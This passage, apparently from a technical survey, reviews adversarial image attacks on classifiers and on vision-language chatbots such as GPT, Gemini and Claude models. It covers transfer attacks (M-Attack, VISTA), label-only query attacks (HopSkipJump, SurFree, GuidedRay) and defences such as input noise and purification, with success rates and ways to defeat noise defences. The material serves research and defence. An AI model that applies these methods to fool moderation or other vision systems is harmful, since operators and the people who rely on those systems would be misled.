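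Zhang and colleagues name two conditions for transfer. The change must also move the features in the chatbot's own, unknown encoder, and the moved features must alter the answer after passing through the projector and the language model. Using several encoders helps with the first condition. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder usually has little effect on the others, so the search favours changes that affect many encoders in the same way. Those changes are more likely to affect an unseen encoder too, since models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

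Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this explanation in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They varied the set of encoders and measured how often three chatbots described the target image. The CLIP encoders in the test differ in the size of the patches they cut the picture into.

| Encoders used as substitutes | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
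|---|---|---|---|
| Two with 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two with 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Four with a mix of 14, 16 and 32 | 99% | 97% | 67% |

Changing the patch size raised the success rate on Claude 3.7 from 6% to 70%. The mixed set came close to the best result on all three chatbots, so an attacker who doesn't know which encoder the target uses can cover several possibilities at once.

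Random cropping also reduces overfitting. M-Attack, an earlier attack from Zhao's group, compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target image at every step, so the pattern can't depend on exactly where the patch borders fall. But the gradients at successive steps point in almost unrelated directions. The group's newer version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops per step and adds a few images similar to the target.

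Which parts of the picture the attack changes is still partly a matter of luck. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of the patches that mattered most to each encoder. They measured overlap as the number of patches two encoders shared divided by the number that either selected, so identical choices score 1. SigLIP scored 0.16 with one CLIP encoder and 0.10 with another, while two random selections would score about 0.11. Encoders can therefore identify the same content in a picture while relying on very different parts of it.

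### VISTA: finding the vulnerable regions by asking

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, use a chatbot's answers to decide where to change an image. Their attack, VISTA, covers a small square of the original photograph in grey and asks the chatbot three questions: one to get a neutral description, one to test whether it sees the target object, and one to suggest that the object is there. VISTA repeats this for 40 squares and also asks for one description of the uncovered photograph, for a total of 3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries. The attack may use more of its perturbation budget where covering a square changes the answers most. The gradients still come only from the public encoders.

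VISTA has two versions. VISTA-Victim sends the 121 queries to the chatbot under attack. VISTA-Proxy sends them to Qwen3-VL, an open model on the attacker's own machine, so the target receives nothing until the image is finished.

The main test used 100 random pairs of original and target images, eight encoders and a budget of 16/255. The target models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. FOA-Attack, shown in the table, is another recent attack that matches features without querying the target model.

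| Attack | Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The highest success rates, 93% without queries and 97% with them, are both for GPT-5, where the older M-Attack did just as well. With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals on GPT-5 run from 90% to 98% for M-Attack and from 92% to 99% for VISTA-Victim, so these results don't reliably rank the two attacks. VISTA's clear advantage is on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the intervals are far apart. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the information from the grey squares, VISTA-Victim's success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%.

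The budget matters just as much. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 82% of images with GPT-5, 46% with Gemini and 5% with Claude. At 4/255, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%. Larger budgets also make the changes easier to see. Zhao and colleagues showed people a mix of clean images and ones altered by M-Attack-V2 and asked them to label each one. People spotted 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, with few false alarms at either budget. Most altered images would probably pass a casual glance, but a suspicious viewer would notice many of them.

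### What counts as a success

A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a description can be partly right. In the VISTA tests, the chatbot described both the altered image and the target image, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as a success. The results depend heavily on that threshold:

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
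|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The low threshold is defensible for measuring whether a description broadly matches the target image. Three people judged 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results without seeing the automatic verdicts and counted 77.7% as successes, compared with 79.3% under the 0.3 rule. So the chatbots usually described something like the target image, but they reproduced its details much less often. Each target image had three keywords, and VISTA-Victim got all three into the description in only 22% of cases on GPT-5, 17% on Gemini and 13% on Claude. An attacker who needs the chatbot to report one specific detail should expect a success rate closer to these.

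A wrong description also does no harm until a person or another program acts on it, for example when a moderation system approves a picture because the chatbot described something harmless. The experiments mostly scored the chatbot's descriptions of images. A complete attack could succeed much less often, because the wrong description would have to contain whatever the next step depends on.

The attack also works outside programming interfaces. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 selected VISTA-Proxy images by hand through the chatbots' ordinary websites, and 92% succeeded. Whatever resizing or compression the websites applied did not remove the perturbation.

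### Newer chatbots

Zhao and colleagues tested newer models, again with 100 pairs and a budget of 16/255. None of the attacks in this table queried the target while making the image.

| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
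| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |

OpenAI's newer models are harder to fool. M-Attack succeeded on 98% of images with GPT-5 in the same group's tests, but on 40% or less with the three GPT-6 models. A better attack recovered much of the loss, and adding two more public encoders recovered more. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% with GPT-6 Astra, 52% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% with GPT-6 Luna. The larger set gives a better estimate, because success rates on GPT-6 Luna varied from 58% to 76% across separate runs on 100 pairs.

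Claude seems to have moved the other way, so a newer chatbot is not necessarily more robust. M-Attack succeeded on 9% of images with Sonnet 4.6 in the VISTA tests and on 85% with Sonnet 5.5 in Zhao's. The two groups used different models as judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a different judge probably doesn't explain such a large gap. One possible explanation is that the newer model's encoder is more like the public ones. The results for different patch sizes show how much that similarity can matter, but outsiders can't check how similar the encoders are.

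More reasoning at answer time gives little protection, because the reasoning starts from features that are already wrong. Zhao and colleagues tried M-Attack-V2 on o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. In some cases o3 remarked on a suspicious-looking area, inspected it and still described the target image. VISTA-Proxy's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped only from 64% to 60% when extended reasoning was on.

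Some published attacks transfer less well. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) matches features at several depths inside a CLIP encoder and reports better transfer to commercial models than earlier methods. In Zhao's tests on the six newer chatbots, the attack succeeded on only 1% to 4% of images. Zhao's group had to replace some reference images that were not public, which may have weakened the attack, but the gap suggests caution about success rates that only an attack's inventors have measured.

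### Defences when there are no queries to watch

The operator could at least have noticed the 2016 attack, since it sent hundreds or thousands of unusual images to the target, though Papernot and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could spread the queries across several accounts. Hiding the scores would not have helped, since the group discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned with its labels.

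Operators have even fewer defenses against the newer attacks. The attacker doesn't compare the model's answers, so adding random noise to them or hiding the scores doesn't help. Monitoring for series of similar queries doesn't help either, because the attacker sends only one ordinary upload. If an operator blocked all 121 probing queries that VISTA-Victim uses, the attacker could switch to VISTA-Proxy, and the success rate would fall only from 97% to 93% on GPT-5, from 85% to 81% on Gemini and from 70% to 64% on Claude.

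Attackers can't check whether an image works before they send it. This limitation matters most where a single failure has consequences, such as a blocked account, and little where anyone can upload another picture.

An operator can still alter the incoming image before the model processes it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied several common filters to 50 of their adversarial images. Without a filter, 94% succeeded against GPT-5. JPEG compression left the rate between 90% and 96%, and resizing made little difference. Adding random noise reduced it to 68%, simple averaging to 56%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to 64%. These last three filters also degrade honest users' images.

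Zhao and colleagues tested a stronger method, DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and then has an image-generating model remove it. A light application reduced M-Attack-V2's success to 72% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.5 and 20% on Claude 3.7. A heavier one brought all three below 10%, but at that strength the method nearly redraws the picture and may change details that a user cares about. Both groups applied the filters to finished adversarial images. An adaptive attacker would include the filter in the optimization, so these figures probably overstate how well the defences work.

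The remaining option is to change the model, but the 2016 experiments showed that this doesn't always protect it. Defensive distillation, a defence of the time, shrank the model's gradients around the training images. This stopped attacks that used the target's own gradients, but adversarial examples made on an ordinary substitute still worked, because the substitute had gradients to follow and the target's decision boundary was as close to those images as before. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking.

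They saw a similar effect when they trained a digit classifier on attacked images with a budget of 0.15. Attacks with a budget of 0.3 succeeded 39% of the time when they came from a substitute, but only 10% of the time when they used the classifier's own gradient. After training with a budget of 0.3, the substitute's examples succeeded only 1.3% of the time, though the rate rose to 10.3% when the attack's budget increased to 0.4, beyond what the training had covered.

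## HopSkipJump: finding the boundary from yes-or-no answers

An attacker without a good substitute model can query the target directly with slightly different versions of one image and compare the answers. HopSkipJump, a 2019 attack that researchers still use as a benchmark in 2026, requires only the labels. It estimates the direction of the decision boundary much as earlier attacks estimated the slope of a score.

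### Estimating a slope from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the slope for one number in the image at a time:

slopeᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is a loss that the attacker computes from the model's scores and wants to lower, eᵢ is a change to the i-th number alone, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. This method is called finite differences. An input to Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, so a full estimate takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of estimates.

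ZOO therefore updated only 128 randomly chosen numbers per round. It also built the change from a pattern of 32 by 32 coloured pixels, enlarged to the size of the photograph, which left only 3,072 numbers to set. Within 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs. The changes were about three times as long as those of an attack with access to the true gradient. Trained networks often give one class nearly all the probability, so ZOO used the logarithms of the scores, which preserve visible differences among the small probabilities.

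*Natural evolution strategies*, or NES, changes the whole image at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* used it in this form:

slope ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the score of the attacker's target class, each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise, σ is the strength of the noise and n is the number of patterns. Patterns that raise the score get positive weights and those that lower it get negative weights, so the sum points roughly in the direction that raises the score fastest.

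The same experiments measured how many more queries an attacker needs when the operator hides information. All of them attacked Inception-v3, aimed for a chosen wrong label and limited the ℓ∞ perturbation to 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone. In the label-only attack, the attacker estimated a score by submitting many randomly noised copies of the image and counting how often the model returned the chosen label. The image-recognition company Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the attack with all the scores would have cost less than $30 and the label-only attack about $6,500.

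### Random search

An attacker who can see confidence scores can also attack without the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) picked a random direction from a fixed set and either added it to the image or subtracted it. Their attack took fewer than 20 lines of code and required only that the confidence scores be continuous.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes larger changes. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering the pixel values in each by the full budget ε. At every step, the attacker picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each colour. The attacker keeps the square if it shrinks the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, and otherwise discards it and tries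 another. The squares start large and become smaller on a fixed schedule.

On ImageNet networks, with any wrong label counting as success, this attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous ℓ∞ attack. Masked gradients don't stop it, because it never follows a gradient. But it doesn't work with labels alone, because the attacker must see the margin change well before the label does.

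### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, a label-only method that Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, follows the decision boundary towards the original image. The attacker starts with random noise or, to obtain a particular label, with a picture of that class. At each step, the attacker first moves in a random direction while keeping the same distance from the original image. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves slightly closer and checks again. The attacker undoes any move that restores the correct label.

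The attacker adjusts the size of the sideways step according to how often such steps keep the wrong label. Next to a flat boundary, about half of random sideways steps should keep it. If far fewer do, the boundary is curving over that distance, and the attacker shortens the step.

The final changes were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but the attack was slow, using about 1.2 million queries per image against ResNet-50 on ImageNet before it stopped improving. An attacker who only wanted an unnoticeable change could stop much sooner. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognised brands and celebrities, using only the top name that each returned. Those models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

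### Step one: halving the line

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, noticed that the Boundary Attack wastes its rejected steps. A rejected step also tells the attacker which side of the boundary a point is on. HopSkipJump uses both kinds of answer, which it writes as

φ(x′) = +1 if x′ gets a label the attacker wants, and −1 if it doesn't.

If the attacker will accept any wrong label, φ is +1 whenever the label is wrong. The attack starts from one mislabeled image, which the attacker can make by blending more and more noise into the original until the label changes. It then repeats three steps.

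The first step finds the boundary on the straight line between the original and the wrongly labelled image. Suppose the two images are 10 apart and the label changes at a distance of 3.3 from the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, at 5, and gets a wrong label, so the boundary lies between 0 and 5. The point at 2.5 gets the correct label, which leaves the stretch from 2.5 to 5. The point at 3.75 gets a wrong label, which leaves 2.5 to 3.75. Each query halves the stretch, so ten queries reduce it to 10/2¹⁰, about 0.01.

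HopSkipJump goes further than this, because the next step needs a point very close to the boundary. For a photograph of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, its ℓ2 version requires about 26 labels. This count grows only with the logarithm of the image size, so the step needs few labels even for large pictures.

The halving depends on repeatable answers. Suppose the model had some randomness and happened to return the correct label at 5. The attacker would then search only between 5 and 10, where every later point gets a wrong label, and would end up at 5, missing the boundary by 1.7. More halving wouldn't correct the mistake, since the search never returns to a stretch it has ruled out.

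Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with a digit classifier that took a majority vote over random points around each image. The halving became unstable near the boundary, so they stopped it once the remaining stretch was a hundredth of the line. With that adjustment, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 82% of the digits within 2,000 queries, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause later designed a version, *PopSkipJump*, for models that give random answers.

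### Step two: averaging the probes

The attacker now has a point x on the boundary and needs to know which way the boundary faces. The second step sends B probes, each a short distance from x in a random direction, and averages the directions:

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here u_b is the b-th random direction, with length 1, δ is the length of each probe, and the sum runs over all B probes. The average includes a direction unchanged if it leads to a wrong label and reversed if it leads back to the correct one, so that all the directions point towards the wrong-label side. Their parts along the boundary tend to cancel, leaving the part that points straight across it.

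For example, in two dimensions, let the boundary be a vertical line with the wrong label on its right, and let the four probes be (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The first and last land on the right and keep their signs. The other two land on the left, so the attacker reverses them to get (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The average of the four is (0.7, 0), which points directly to the right, although no single probe did and the attacker saw no scores.

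The cancellation is much less complete in a photograph with 150,528 dimensions, where typically only about 0.2% of a random direction's length leads across the boundary. Averaging 100 probes raises that tenfold to about 2%, which is still a poor estimate, because the accuracy grows with the square root of the number of probes.

This step depends on a locally smooth boundary. Let S be the margin by which the best wanted label beats the others, so that φ is the sign of S, and let L be a limit on how fast the gradient of S changes from one point to the next. Chen and colleagues proved that the cosine of the angle between the expected average and the true gradient is at least

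1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where d is the number of dimensions. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are identical. The guarantee weakens when the boundary curves sharply (large L), when the probes are long (large δ) or when the margin changes slowly across the boundary (small ‖∇S‖). If the boundary were jagged on the scale of the probes, the labels would say little about its overall direction.

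HopSkipJump keeps the error small as images grow by setting δ to the current distance from the original, divided by d. For a photograph at a distance of 10, each probe is about 0.00007 long. Spread over all the pixels, this is far smaller than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so rounding would erase it. An attacker who can upload only ordinary files would have to use longer probes, for which the guarantee is weaker.

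The halving also never ends exactly on the boundary, so more probes may land on one side than the other. To correct for this, the attack subtracts the average of the B answers from each answer before weighting the directions.

### Step three: stepping and returning

The third step moves the image along v, deeper into the region with the wrong label. The next halving then brings it back towards the original image along a new line, which usually meets the boundary at a point closer to the original image.

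Suppose the original lies at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line three units to its right, and the attacker has reached the boundary at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the original. A step of 5 to the right leads to (8, 4). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (3, 1.5), which is 3.35 from the original. Another round reduces the distance to about 3.11, and the shortest possible distance is 3.

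In round t, the attacker first tries a step equal to the current distance divided by √t and halves it until the label is wrong. Each round uses 100√t probes, so later estimates are more accurate. A budget of 1,000 queries is enough for only about five rounds, and most of the queries are probes whose results are averaged.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median distance between the original and the altered image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

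| Goal and norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Any wrong label, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| One chosen label, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| One chosen label, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Any wrong label, ℓ∞ | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
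| Any wrong label, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

An ℓ2 distance of 9.75, spread evenly over the photograph, changes each number by about six of the 255 steps, and a distance of 0.84 by about half a step. Targeted attacks remained much harder, partly because they start from an arbitrary picture of the chosen class and can get stuck far from the original.

Hiding the scores still makes the attack harder, though by much less than the 2018 figures suggested. In a targeted ℓ∞ attack on the same photographs, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.091 after 20,000 queries. NES with full scores met a limit of 0.05 with a median of 11,550 queries, although on a different network.

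Masking the gradient gave little protection. On digits, with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled a network trained with defensive distillation 86% of the time within 1,000 queries and 99% within 50,000.

### Spending fewer queries on the slope

Long before these attacks, people who wanted to remove invisible watermarks from pictures faced the same problem with a sealed detector that answered only "marked" or "not marked". In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) trace the halving search and the estimate at the boundary to that literature, which began in 1997, and describe HopSkipJump as very similar to one of its attacks.

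Their own attack uses no queries to estimate the slope. The attacker picks a random direction and takes the plane containing that direction, the original image and the current boundary point. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on that line closest to the original lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point. The attacker tries a few points on this circle, at first up to 30 degrees to either side. When the model mislabels one, the attacker uses a halving search to find the best angle. A turn of 30 degrees shortens the distance to the original by 13%. If no point works, the attacker picks another direction, and the failed attempt has taken only a handful of queries.

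Maho and colleagues tested SurFree against the network ResNet-18 on 350 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it produced an image within an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original that the network gave any wrong label.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

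Skipping the slope explains only part of this improvement. SurFree built its changes from half of the possible wave patterns in each small block of the picture, mainly the smoother ones, whereas HopSkipJump worked on raw pixels. When SurFree worked on raw pixels, its mean distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.22 to 17.20. QEBA estimates the slope as HopSkipJump does, but only among smooth patterns, and it came much closer to SurFree's result than HopSkipJump did. Each query reveals more about the boundary when there are fewer dimensions to search. After 10,000 queries, QEBA had the smallest mean distance, 2.09, against 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. Estimating the slope seems to become worthwhile once the attacker can make enough queries.

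### Label-only attacks up to 2026

Some later attacks use fewer queries for the halving. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating the boundary exactly along either. The attacker tries both at the same distance, and if only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better. Other attacks return to using a substitute model. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) introduces two attacks, one of which uses substitutes to improve its slope estimate, and reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods.

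*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses HopSkipJump's average, with the same weights of +1 and −1, but applies it to random changes in a compressed description of the image. A decoder network converts each change into pixels, which the attacker adds to the original photograph. At 5,000 queries, the altered pictures scored above 0.99 on a standard measure of visual similarity whose maximum is 1. This score can't be compared directly with a success rate at a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget.

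In targeted attacks, it is also hard to find any promising direction at all. In *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts with a picture of the wanted class. For each number in the original image, the attacker notes only whether the corresponding number in this picture is higher or lower, then moves every number in the original up or down accordingly, all by the same amount. One query tests whether this produces the wanted label. If it doesn't, the attacker rotates, crops or recolours the picture and tries again. After a success, the attacker reverses the direction for one block of numbers at a time and keeps each reversal that reduces the change required.

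The query counts of these attacks come from very different tests:

| Attack | Dataset and network | Goal | Limit on the change | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (2017) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | None, smallest ℓ2 change sought | 1.2 million (average) | No further improvement |
| NES with labels only (2018) | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | Chosen label | ℓ∞ of 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% success |
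| HopSkipJump (2019) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | None, smallest ℓ2 change sought | 1,000 | Median ℓ2 distance 9.75 |
| SurFree (2020) | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Any wrong label | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,000 | 57% success |
| GuidedRay (2026) | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Chosen label | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% success |
| GuidedRay (2026) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Chosen label | ℓ∞ of 0.03 | 5,000 | 81.0% success |

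The table suggests that attacks came to need about a thousand times fewer queries, but much of that drop comes from easier goals. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries to find a nearly minimal change, whereas HopSkipJump's change after 1,000 queries was still more than ten times as large as its change after 20,000. GuidedRay's ImageNet budget of 0.2 allows every pixel value to move by 51 of the 255 steps, which is plainly visible.

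Comparisons within a single experiment give a better idea of progress. HopSkipJump got closer to the original with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. SurFree succeeded slightly more often with 500 queries than HopSkipJump did with 2,000. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, GuidedRay reached a success rate of about 31% with 1,000 queries, while HopSkipJump needed 3,000. On ImageNet, GuidedRay needed 3,000 queries to match the rate HopSkipJump reached with 5,000. Each improvement reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of roughly two to four, at least at these query counts.

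How much the attacker knows also matters. When Yuan and colleagues gave GuidedRay 30 pictures of the wanted class instead of one, its success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. Training the model on attacked images greatly reduced the attack's success. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, GuidedRay succeeded only 5.7% of the time with the same number of queries.

For a public service, these differences determine whether an attack is practical. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about 33 seconds and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. They also expected monitoring for similar queries to stop the slower attacks first. All label-only attacks of the time had to query the model close to its boundary, so Chen and colleagues suggested that the operator could hinder them by widening the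 boundary, answering "unknown" whenever the model's confidence is low.

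## Random noise and reshaped scores as defences

Attackers who query a model compare its answers, so an operator can hinder them by adding random noise. Alternatively, the operator can keep the answers repeatable but alter the scores so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Both methods work on an already trained model and can slow an attack considerably. It is much less clear how much of the slowdown remains once the attacker knows about the defence.

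### Noise on every input

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a very simple version. When someone submits an image x, the model answers for

x + νv

instead. Here v is a new pattern of random noise for each query, and ν sets its strength. The operator usually can't tell an attacker's query from an honest one, so every image gets noise.

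The noise has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be weak enough to leave honest users' answers almost unchanged, but strong enough to ruin the attacker's comparisons. An attacker who wants the slope in a direction u now measures

[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ

where μ is the size of the attacker's probe and v₁ and v₂ are two separate noise patterns. If the noise is much weaker than the probe, the result still mostly reflects the probe. If it is much stronger, the result mostly reflects the difference between v₁ and v₂. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the ratio ν/μ.

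The attacker chooses the probe size μ, so they can respond to the noise by using larger probes. When ν and μ were both 0.01, the score-based attack NES still succeeded on almost every CIFAR-10 image. But larger probes measure the slope less accurately, because the network's scores do not change linearly with its input. On an ImageNet network, NES's success rate fell from 94.9% to 77.2% when μ rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

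An operator therefore wants to add more noise than the attacker can match. Qin and colleagues trained the network a little further on noisy images so that it would tolerate the added noise. They then tuned each attack against each defence, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

| Dataset and defence | Accuracy without an attack | NES success rate | Square Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
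| CIFAR-10, none | 96.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, extra training and noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet, none | 74.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, extra training and noise of 0.05 | 71.2% | 57.9% | 85.4% |

Noise alone did little against Square Attack, which searches with large squares rather than tiny probes. On CIFAR-10, much of the protection against NES came from the extra training, since the retrained network reduced NES's success rate to 59.3% even without noise at test time.

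### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. Suppose a probe changes the true score by 0.001, and each answer includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise in the difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. If the attacker averages the differences over n pairs of queries, the remaining noise, called the standard error, is 0.014/√n. With 800 pairs it is 0.0005, half the true change, so the attacker will judge the sign of the change correctly about 98% of the time.

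Those 800 pairs use 1,600 queries for a single comparison, which would take two without noise. An attack that makes 1,000 such comparisons would need 1.6 million queries. Noise can therefore greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs, but it doesn't make the attack impossible.

The general rule is

n = 8 × (noise ÷ change in score)²

so the price is very sensitive to the size of the probe. If the attacker makes the probe ten times larger and the score changes by 0.01 instead of 0.001, eight pairs are enough. An attacker will usually want to enlarge the probes as far as the network's bending allows before repeating any queries.

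Averaging repeated queries also helps some attacks more than others. Square Attack makes a yes-or-no decision at every step, and noise can make it choose wrongly. When Qin and colleagues averaged ten answers for each input, within the same total of 10,000 queries, its success rate against a noisy CIFAR-10 network rose from 69.9% to 87.9%. NES already averages over many random patterns, and on ImageNet its success rate fell slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%, because the repeated queries left it fewer steps.

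Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging has a limited effect, partly because their bound on the attacker's error does not shrink to zero even with unlimited repetition. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that this is an upper bound, which only limits how large the error can be. To support the defence, it would have to be a lower bound, showing that the error must be at least a certain size. The objection is sound, so the case for the defence depends on the experiments.

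### Noise inside the network

An operator can add the noise to an intermediate layer's output instead of to the image. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) analysed this variant in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They found that an attacker is more likely to choose a wrong direction when the score's sensitivity to that output is high relative to its sensitivity to the image. In their measurements, this relative sensitivity rose as an image moved towards an adversarial example, so the noise should hinder the attacker more as the attack proceeds.

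For a fair comparison, they set the noise so that both versions reduced accuracy on clean images by about the same amount. On CIFAR-10, where that reduction was about two percentage points, they ran Square Attack for 10,000 queries against VGG19. The network classified 27.1% of the attacked images correctly with noise on the input and 58.4% with noise on internal layers, compared with 0.1% without a defence. The advantage of internal noise was much smaller on other networks. On DeiT, a vision transformer, accuracy under attack was 67.6% with input noise and 67.9% with internal noise.

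Averaging removed most of the protection on VGG19. When the attacker averaged ten answers for each comparison, with the same total of 10,000 queries, accuracy under attack fell from 27.1% to 3.2% for input noise and from 58.4% to 23.1% for internal noise. A test that omits averaging can therefore make a randomised defence look much stronger than it is.

### Noise that depends on the image

An operator can defeat simple repetition by computing the noise from the image itself, for example by seeding the random-number generator with the pixel values. The same image then always gets the same noise, so sending it 800 times reveals no more than sending it once.

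The attacker can send slightly different copies instead. In a linear classifier with 10,000 input pixels and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, changing one pixel by one of the 255 brightness steps moves the true score by only about 0.00004 but produces completely different noise. Changing a different pixel each time gives the attacker more than enough copies for 800 pairs. The small changes in the true score mostly cancel, because some weights are positive and others negative.

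The operator could respond by adding the same noise to the scores of similar images. But the attacker compares similar images, so the shared noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from the other. If the noise instead varies between neighbouring images, it averages out when the attacker combines results from several neighbours.

### PopSkipJump: matching the queries to the noise

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how much noise weakens HopSkipJump, whose binary search depends on repeatable answers. On handwritten digits, randomly changing 5% of the labels the model returned raised the typical change per pixel in HopSkipJump's final images from 0.006 to 0.022, and changing 10% raised it to 0.036. Sending each query three times and taking the majority label reduced the 10% figure to 0.013, still above the 0.006 without noise.

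PopSkipJump, an adaptation of HopSkipJump, kept the figure at 0.006 in both cases, using only about a third more queries than HopSkipJump. It replaces HopSkipJump's halving search with a statistical one. The attacker assumes that, along the line from the original image to a mislabelled one, the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve whose midpoint, steepness and background rate of random errors are unknown. The attacker starts by treating all values as equally plausible, then queries the point whose answer should be most informative, updates the plausibility of each combination, and repeats. The search stops when further queries would save no more queries in the next step than they use.

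In the next step, the attacker estimates the direction of the boundary by averaging probes, as in HopSkipJump. The search has already revealed how noisy the answers are, so the attacker can calculate how many probes will give the accuracy that HopSkipJump would reach without noise. If the boundary is sharp and each answer is wrong with probability ε, the number of probes grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

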